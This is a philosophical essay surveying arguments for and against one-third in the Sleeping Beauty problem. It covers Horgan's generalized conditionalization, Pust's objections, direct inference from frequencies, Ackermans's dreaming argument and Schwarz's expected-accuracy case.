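Horgan and Mahtani base their 2013 argument for 1/3 on a broader updating rule called generalized conditionalization. In *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II* (2015), Horgan lists two ways it goes beyond ordinary conditionalization. It sometimes uses possibilities about the present moment that the thinker could not have considered earlier. It also lets her bracket old evidence and then conditionalize on it, as Horgan's Beauty does with A. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which the thinker brackets only what she has just learned.

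Horgan and Mahtani maintain that their argument is immune to both attacks in Pust's 2008 paper. Bracketing old evidence could give it this immunity. Suppose, for example, that Beauty, once awake, brackets the rule that the experimenters let her sleep through Tuesday after heads. She still knows that she is awake, that the coin is fair, and that today is Monday or Tuesday. None of this connects the coin with the day, so she gives each of the four combinations of coin result and day a probability of 1/4. H2 is now the possibility that the coin landed heads and she is awake on Tuesday. When she takes the rule back into account, it excludes H2, and the other three possibilities rise to 1/3 each. Pust's objection that nobody could be in the required epistemic situation does not apply, because Beauty could easily have been awake without knowing the rule.

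A halfer can still dispute how Beauty takes the rule back into account. The rule excludes H2, but it also specifies that after heads she wakes only on Monday. The halfer can say that Beauty should therefore move the 1/4 from H2 to H1, which leaves heads at 1/2 and T1 and T2 at 1/4 each. After all, learning the rules of a game does not usually give one information about a coin that has already been tossed. The thirder will answer that Beauty learns this rule while knowing that she is awake today, and that under the rule she was less likely to be awake today if the coin landed heads. But this treats her being awake today as something that might not have been so. Bracketing the rule avoids an impossible starting point, but it doesn't settle whether she can treat her being awake that way, which is what Horgan and Pust were arguing about in 2008.

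Pust raised several objections to Horgan and Mahtani's argument in his reply, *Beauty and generalized conditionalization* (2014). In the 2015 paper, Horgan concludes that these objections do not undermine the argument but do show that it needs several further elaborations. He supplies them and considers them plausible in their own right.

In the same paper, Horgan cites Alan Hájek's *What conditional probability could not be*. Hájek argues that conditional probability is the basic notion, and that the usual ratio of two unconditional probabilities does not define it. It would be natural for Horgan to take this view, because the value of 1/4 for H2 would then be a conditional probability from the start, the probability of H2 given the information that remains after bracketing, and nobody would need an unconditional credence of 1/4 in H2. Someone could still doubt that the remaining information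 supports H2 to any definite degree.

### Certainty about one's own credences

*A Conflict between Indexical Credal Transparency and Relevance Confirmation*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, concerns the standard account of evidence that Pust started from in 2007 and does not discuss Sleeping Beauty. On that account, E is evidence for H only if it makes H more probable given background knowledge K. Pust takes this to compare two possible bodies of total knowledge, one containing everything in the other plus E. He argues that no two such bodies exist for an ideally rational thinker.

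His premise is a principle that he calls Indexical Credal Transparency. If an ideally rational thinker's credence in H is x, she is certain that her own current credence in H is x. In symbols,

P(H) = x only if P(P<sub>now</sub>(H) = x) = 1,

where P<sub>now</sub>(H) means "my credence in H now". The principle covers only what she knows about herself as herself and about the present as the present. Pust has to be certain of what he now believes, but he need not be certain of what the author of his paper believes at 11.01 p.m. on 3 April 2018, even if he is that author and that is the time.

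Pust gives several reasons for the principle, some of which resemble standard arguments for obeying the laws of probability. Suppose a woman's credence in rain is 0.6, but she is only 80% sure that her credence is 0.6. She would consider 20 pence a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if her credence in rain is anything other than 0.6. A bookmaker who knows her credences can sell her this bet and be sure of keeping the money. Her credences would also be more accurate, whatever the rest of the world is like, if she were certain that her credence in rain is 0.6.

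Mahtani, Horgan's co-author, has argued that one can keep the betting arguments for the laws of probability while rejecting the betting argument for transparency. Pust replies in *Dutch Books and Logical Form* that her account fails to support some highly plausible requirements of coherence and does not undermine the argument for transparency. He acknowledges that a full defence of transparency would also have to answer Timothy Williamson, who denies that people are always in a position to know their own mental states, but leaves that for a later occasion.

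The example of the die shows how the derivation works. Let E be "The number is even", and let K be everything the thinker knows before she hears the report. Her credence in E is 1/2, so by transparency K includes the certainty "My credence in E is now 1/2". There are two ways to compare this with a situation in which she knows E.

- At the same time, if she had already heard the report, she would instead be certain that her credence in E is now 1. Adding this to K produces a contradiction, and P(H | K and E) is undefined.
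- At a later time, after the report, she is certain that her credence in E is then 1. If the two statements about "now" can be compared, they contradict each other as before. If they cannot, it is because neither is thinkable at the other time. There is then no contradiction, but each body of knowledge includes something that the other lacks.

In both cases, each body of total knowledge lacks something the other contains. This result would also follow from a weaker premise, that a rational thinker is always certain whether or not she is certain of something. The argument also goes further than Pust's 2007 argument about existence. Pust points out that "I exist now" may express something new at each moment, which would prevent total knowledge from simply growing over time. This would not prevent a comparison between two alternatives at a single moment, because the thinker exists in both.

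### The proposal to leave self-knowledge out

The obvious remedy is to leave claims about one's own credences out of K and E. In the die case, the probability of a six then rises from 1/6 to 1/3 as usual. Pust replies that this detaches the standard account from the idea that made it attractive, which is that knowing E makes it rational to be more confident of H. To apply that idea, one would have to ask how confident of H an ideally rational thinker would be if she were certain of E but unaware of her certainty. Given transparency, she could not be in that state. On the usual theory of conditionals, every conditional that supposes something impossible is trivially true, so the question has no informative answer. Pust adds that people would not normally accept E as evidence for H merely because it raises the probability of H once they set aside some of what else is known.

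Pust also considers comparing the two total situations with the self-knowledge kept in both. He thinks such comparisons make sense and that people often know the results. For example, the thinker should be more confident of a six after the report than before it. But this compares the support that two different bodies of evidence give H, and does not isolate what E contributes. Pust suggests that people accept the standard account because they confuse the two kinds of comparison.

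He is therefore inclined to give up the standard account. The drawback is considerable, since he can no longer say that some part of a rational thinker's total evidence justifies more confidence in a hypothesis than the rest would.

Konstantin Genin (2017), who commented on an early version at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, suspected that the problem was less widespread. He points out that knowledge, certainty and evidence differ, so a result about certainties may not carry over to evidence. In the usual models, someone who has seen two heads and then a tail has evidence that the sequence begins with those three results. This adds to her earlier evidence without contradicting it. The model contains no statement that exactly three tosses have happened so far, but one can infer the number from the amount of evidence. Genin suggests that the ticks of a stopwatch could indicate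 the time in the same way. This may work for ordinary observers, but Beauty cannot use it, because the drug leaves her with the same amount of evidence on Monday as on Tuesday.

### How far the argument counts against Horgan

Pust's conclusion does not strengthen his case as it first appears to, because his argument applies to the report about the die as well as to Horgan's preliminary probabilities. It is a general argument against explaining evidence in terms of bodies of information that could not be anyone's total knowledge, and Horgan's probabilities are relative to such a body. But Pust's 2008 objection allowed a person to set aside the report about the die, and by the later paper's standard, what remains is not a possible body of total knowledge either. It would contain either certainty about the report's content without the report itself, or no view about one's own credence at all.

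Pust can still compare the thinker's confidence after the report with her confidence in a possible situation where she has not heard it, but he cannot do the same for Beauty. This difference does not settle how strongly Beauty's total evidence supports heads.

The die example also raises the question of how to calculate such a degree. After the report, the thinker should have a credence of 1/3 in a six. She reaches this figure by ignoring what she knows about her own credences, starting from 1/6 and conditionalizing. If that is legitimate, a calculation can give the right credence even though it starts from information that could not be anyone's total knowledge. Horgan wants to use the same kind of calculation for Beauty. The later argument therefore proves too much as an objection to him, because it would also count against the ordinary calculation about the die.

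A halfer would do better to accept the remedy that Pust rejects. She could leave out only claims about one's own credences. The report about the die would then be evidence in the standard sense, while "I am awake now" would remain in every body of knowledge Beauty could have, and H2 would still have probability zero. The halfer would have to explain why a thinker may ignore one kind of unavoidable self-knowledge but not the other. One possible reason is that a thinker's certainty about her own credences has no bearing on how the die landed, whereas it is disputed whether Beauty's being awake has any bearing on the coin.

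## Arguments for one third that avoid the disputed step (2008 to 2026)

Thirders would not have to settle the dispute about bracketing if they could reach 1/3 without giving H2 a preliminary probability. In 2008, the year he replied to Pust, Horgan helped develop one such argument, which starts from frequencies. In a more recent argument by Lennart Ackermans, Beauty dreams before the experimenters wake her, and during the dream she actually has a credence of 1/4 in H2.

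### Direct inference from frequencies

In *An Objectivist Argument for Thirdism* (2008), the Oscar Seminar, a group of sixteen philosophers including Horgan, John Pollock and Paul Thorn, derived 1/3 by direct inference. Direct inference is reasoning from a general probability to a single case. For example, the general probability that a human baby is female stays the same when a doctor finds that a particular baby is female, although the probability for that baby is then 1. Insurers use direct inference when they set a customer's premium from the record of similar customers. The usual rule is to choose the most specific class to which one knows the case belongs and for which one knows the general probability.

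On Sunday, Beauty knows only that the toss belongs to a Sleeping Beauty experiment and that the experiment is under way. Half of such tosses land heads, so she infers a probability of 1/2. After waking she knows more, namely that she woke a short while ago, perhaps between ten and eleven minutes ago, and remembers no earlier waking. Let δ be the length of that interval in hours, and let the experiment last 72 hours. After tails, there are two stretches of length δ in which this description fits her, and after heads there is only one. If all times count equally, the description has a probability of 2δ/72 after tails and δ/72 after heads. Since the coin is fair, the probability of heads given the description is

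(δ/72) / (δ/72 + 2δ/72) = 1/3.

This calculation doesn't require a credence in H2. It uses a frequency in a class of times, whereas Pust's 2008 objection concerns what Beauty could rationally believe. In the seminar's version of the story, unlike Horgan's, Beauty wakes on Tuesday whichever way the coin lands, but after heads she remembers Monday. She can therefore rule out H2 because she has no such memory, rather than because she is awake. The result is the same in Horgan's version, which has the same number of relevant stretches.

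The seminar also considers a biased coin. If the chance of heads is a, the probability of heads on waking is a/(2 − a), which is 1/2 when a is 2/3. The members doubt that other arguments can handle this case as easily, but Horgan's can. With A bracketed, H1 and H2 each have a preliminary probability of a/2, and T1 and T2 each have (1 − a)/2. Conditionalizing on A then gives the same probability of heads, a/(2 − a).

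Pust replied in *Sleeping Beauty and Direct Inference* (2011) that Beauty can make a competing inference. She knows that the toss belongs to a Sleeping Beauty experiment, and half of all such tosses land heads, so she can infer 1/2 without mentioning the time. The seminar would answer that its own class is more specific, but Pust argues that the rule about specific classes ranks only classes of the same kind. The seminar's class contains triples of a toss, an experiment and a time, whereas his contains pairs of a toss and an experiment. If he is right, neither inference overrides the other, and Beauty cannot reach any conclusion about the coin by direct inference, whether 1/3 or 1/2.

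Thorn (2011), in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity*, answers with the example of a cinema that shows a comedy to ninety people and a documentary to ten. Half the films are documentaries, but only a tenth of the pairs of a person and a film they attended include the documentary. If someone knows only that Pat went to one of the films, the probability that Pat saw the documentary is clearly 1/10, although one class contains films and the other contains pairs. Thorn concludes that the more specific class should take precedence in Beauty's case too, because it reflects more of what she knows about the toss. Horgan was still defending the seminar's argument in *Episteme* in 2019.

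Thorn is right that Pust's restriction is too strict, but a halfer can change the example. Suppose that a friend tosses a coin to choose one of the two films and then introduces you to someone from its audience. The probability that this person saw the documentary is now 1/2, because you know how your friend chose the person, and that knowledge puts the pair in an even more specific class. The halfer can say that Beauty's situation is similar, because she is bound to find herself at a waking however the coin lands. The thirder can reply that your friend introduces only one member of the audience, whereas Beauty is present at both wakings after tails. In a thousand experiments there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. Both sides accept these figures, so the frequencies alone cannot show whether Beauty should count wakings or experiments.

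### Ackermans's dreaming argument

In the June 2026 draft of *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans gives Beauty a lucid dream early on Monday and again early on Tuesday, whichever way the coin lands. She reasons as well in the dream as she does when awake. The experimenters wake her later on Monday, and later on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. They erase her memory of Monday in either case, so she cannot tell the two dreams apart.

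While dreaming, Beauty should have a credence of 1/2 in heads. She has learned since Sunday that it is now Monday or Tuesday, but this is irrelevant to how the coin landed, and she would be dreaming either way. Lewis would have to agree, because he held that the evidence she gets on waking is irrelevant to the coin, so lacking it in the dream cannot affect her credence in heads.

Some of that 1/2 must go to H2, since for all she knows she is dreaming on a Tuesday after heads. When the experimenters wake her, she learns A and conditionalizes on it. If her credence in H2 was positive before waking, her credence in heads then falls below 1/2, as it did with Horgan's preliminary probabilities. This is already a problem for halfers who follow Lewis in letting Beauty conditionalize on what day it is. To reach 1/3, Ackermans adds that the two days are equally likely in the dream and that the day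 is independent of the coin. Her credence in H1 before waking is then 1/4, and her credence in heads after waking is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

The numbers are Horgan's, but Beauty now holds the quarters before she learns A, so her updating is diachronic. The quarters are also easier to justify, because Elga's principle of indifference covers two dreams that are exactly alike from the inside. In an earlier draft, *Sleeping Beauty* (2024), Ackermans defends the independence of coin and day with another example. Someone who has lost track of the day watches a friend toss a coin and hide the result. The friend promises to raise a hand in a minute if and only if the coin landed tails or today is Monday. Until the minute is up, the promise gives that person no reason to change their credence about the coin or the day. Likewise, the waking schedule gives Beauty no reason to change hers during the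 dream.

The dream also provides the possible epistemic situation that Pust had demanded. His argument requires Beauty to be certain that if she is conscious now, the experimenters wake her today. While dreaming, she is conscious but does not know whether they will wake her, so she is not certain of this conditional. In the 2024 draft, Ackermans gives it a probability of 0, but on his own figures it should be 3/4, her credence that they will wake her later that day. Either value blocks Pust's argument, which works only if the probability is 1.

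Two details limit how far this helps Horgan. First, his Beauty sleeps without dreaming, and if she knows this, she must also set that knowledge aside before she can treat the dream as a situation she might be in. Second, in his 2007 version, the experimenters erase her memory only after tails. A Beauty who dreamed on Tuesday after heads would then remember waking on Monday, and could rule out H2 before anyone woke her. Ackermans acknowledges that the argument does not work with this kind of memory loss. It works for Elga's and Lewis's versions, in which the experimenters erase her memory of Monday whichever way the coin lands. Ackermans points out that those who changed this detail did not remark on it, presumably because they didn't think it affected Beauty's credence.

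### Updating from the dream

Dorr had argued for one third using a variant in which the experimenters wake Beauty on both days whether the coin lands heads or tails. After heads they use a weaker drug, so on Tuesday her memory of Monday returns after a minute. When she wakes, she gives each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. If a minute passes and no memory returns, she rules out H2 (heads and Tuesday), and her credence in heads becomes 1/3. Darren Bradley objected in 2003 that this Beauty could have learned that H2 was true, whereas the original Beauty can learn only that it is false. He concluded that the original Beauty cannot conditionalize on its being false.

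Ackermans's dreaming case, unlike Dorr's, keeps this feature of the original. If H2 is true, Beauty sleeps through the day after her dream and never finds out. A halfer could still use Bradley's point against the update itself, by claiming that conditionalization is required only when the things a person might learn cover every possibility. Here they do not cover H2, in which Beauty learns nothing.

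Ackermans gives two replies. First, Schoenfield has argued that in such cases a person should conditionalize on "I learn that E" instead of on E, but this would make no difference to Beauty, who knows that she will learn of her waking if and only if it happens. Second, a halfer who wants to keep heads at 1/2 must move all of Beauty's credence in H2 to H1, and this kind of update gives absurd results elsewhere. Suppose you know that it is June but have no idea of the date. Someone tosses a fair coin and will kill you in five seconds if it lands heads, unless today is 1 June. Five seconds later you are alive. Conditionalization reduces your credence in heads to 1/31, because only one of the thirty heads possibilities is left. The halfer's update would leave it at 1/2 and make you 50% confident that the coin landed heads and today is 1 June. Your survival is strong evidence for tails, even though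 you could never have learned that you were dead.

Pust's general doubts about indexical credence raise a different problem for the update. If Beauty cannot grasp in the morning what "The experimenters wake me today" will express in the afternoon, she has no earlier credence in it to use. Ackermans answers in *Sleeping Beauty* that "today" refers to a whole day, not an instant, so the sentence expresses the same proposition during the dream and after the waking. Unlike "It is now 09:01", it does not change from false to true in between. Beauty also knows that the dream and the waking fall on the same day, because she dreams every morning.

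Ackermans also replies to those who insist that such propositions last only an instant. They still need a way to carry beliefs about the present from one moment to the next. Suppose that a shop is closed only on Mondays. Someone who knows at 13:00 that it is Monday should not become unsure a minute later whether the shop is open. With a rule for carrying credences over, a thinker can work out what she would have believed at the earlier moment if she had already had the new information, and carry that over. Someone who has no idea what day it is is 6/7 confident that the shop is open. If she then learns that it is Monday or Tuesday, her credence should fall to 1/2. Pust could deny that this is conditionalization in the strict sense, but he would have to accept the result or explain what else she should believe.

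### Whether dreams make it a different case

A halfer might accept 1/3 for a Beauty who dreams but keep 1/2 for one who does not. Ackermans first replies that neither Elga nor Lewis rules out dreams, but this matters little if the halfer specifies that Beauty does not dream.

The main reply relies on the principle that two people with the same relevant evidence may rationally have the same credences, which some philosophers call evidentialism. When she wakes, the dreaming Beauty has all the evidence that the dreamless one has, plus the memory of a dream. That memory would be relevant if the experimenters caused dreams only after heads, but she dreams on both days however the coin lands. So if a credence of 1/2 is irrational for her, it is irrational for the dreamless Beauty too. A committed halfer could apply the principle in the other direction and conclude that the dreaming Beauty should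 also have a credence of 1/2, but would then have to find a mistake in the derivation from the dream.

She could instead reject evidentialism and say that it matters how a person got her evidence. The dreaming Beauty updates twice, from Sunday to the dream and from the dream to the waking, while the dreamless Beauty updates once. Ackermans asks why this should change the answer, since even a dreamless Beauty can work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed. If those credences are better, she has a reason to adopt them.

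### Schwarz's argument from expected accuracy

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) defends 1/2 by rejecting evidentialism. He now accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3, even in the original case, and he agrees with Horgan, not Pust, on the disputed step. In 2008 he separated the question of what Beauty's evidence supports from the question of how she should revise her beliefs, and his new argument concerns the second question.

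Schwarz asks which credences Beauty should plan on Sunday to have on waking, if she wants them to be as accurate (close to the truth) as possible, given what she believes on Sunday. She cannot tell the wakings apart, so she must have the same credences at each, once after heads and twice after tails. On the usual measures of accuracy, the best credences are proportional to the weights that the wakings receive in the calculation. Schwarz averages over the two tails wakings, so H1 has a weight of 1/2 and T1 and T2 have 1/4 each. Beauty's credence in heads is then 1/2, and it rises to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis said. Adding up the accuracy of the tails wakings instead would give all three possibilities equal weight, and her credence in heads would be 1/3.

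To defend averaging, Schwarz imagines Fred, who will go through a teleporter in his sleep. The machine will destroy his body and rebuild it on one moon, and if a coin lands tails it will also build a copy on another. If Fred planned for the greatest total accuracy, he would wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, people should grow more and more confident, without any new evidence, of any theory on which they constantly split into copies, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Schwarz thinks this is wrong, and that Beauty should average for the same reason.

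In Schwarz's version of the experiment, Beauty loses her memory of Monday only after tails. Ackermans found that the averaging rule gives different answers when the memory loss follows Lewis's or Elga's description. If the experimenters also erase her memory of Monday after heads, Beauty wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, so her Sunday plan also determines what she believes then. Half of the weight that would otherwise go to H1 goes to Wednesday instead. In Elga's version, they erase her memory of Tuesday too, so she also wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday after tails.

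| Version | When Beauty loses her memory | Weight of H1 | Weight of T1 and of T2 | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, after tails only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, heads or tails | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/7 |

It is hard to believe that Beauty's credence on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday, even though she knows it is not Wednesday. Ackermans strengthens the objection with a case where, if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on a million days and immediately learns the date on all of them except Monday and Tuesday. When she does not know the date, the averaging rule requires her to be 99.9998% confident of heads.

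Ackermans repairs the rule on the halfer's behalf by averaging only over moments that Beauty cannot tell apart. Wednesday then no longer affects the result, and all three versions give 1/2. If Beauty dreams in Lewis's and Elga's versions, the repaired rule gives each possibility 1/4 during the dream, and conditionalizing on A gives heads 1/3. The June draft has 1/2 here, which must be a misprint, because Ackermans then treats the answer as different from a dreamless Beauty's. In a January draft, Ackermans derived 1/3 from the same dreaming credences.

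The repaired rule therefore gives halfers a reason to treat the dreaming case differently, since adding a dream changes which later beliefs the Sunday plan controls directly. Ackermans replies that a person who cares only about accuracy should also consider the beliefs she will have after those. Suppose the experimenters tell Beauty on Monday, shortly after she wakes, what day it is. Her credence in heads will then depend on her credence on waking. If she weights both moments equally and measures accuracy by the Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance from the truth, the best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. This figure depends on the score and the equal weighting, so it is not a rival answer to the puzzle. But a halfer who relies on accuracy has to explain why Beauty should plan for her credences on waking and ignore the ones she will have a few minutes later.
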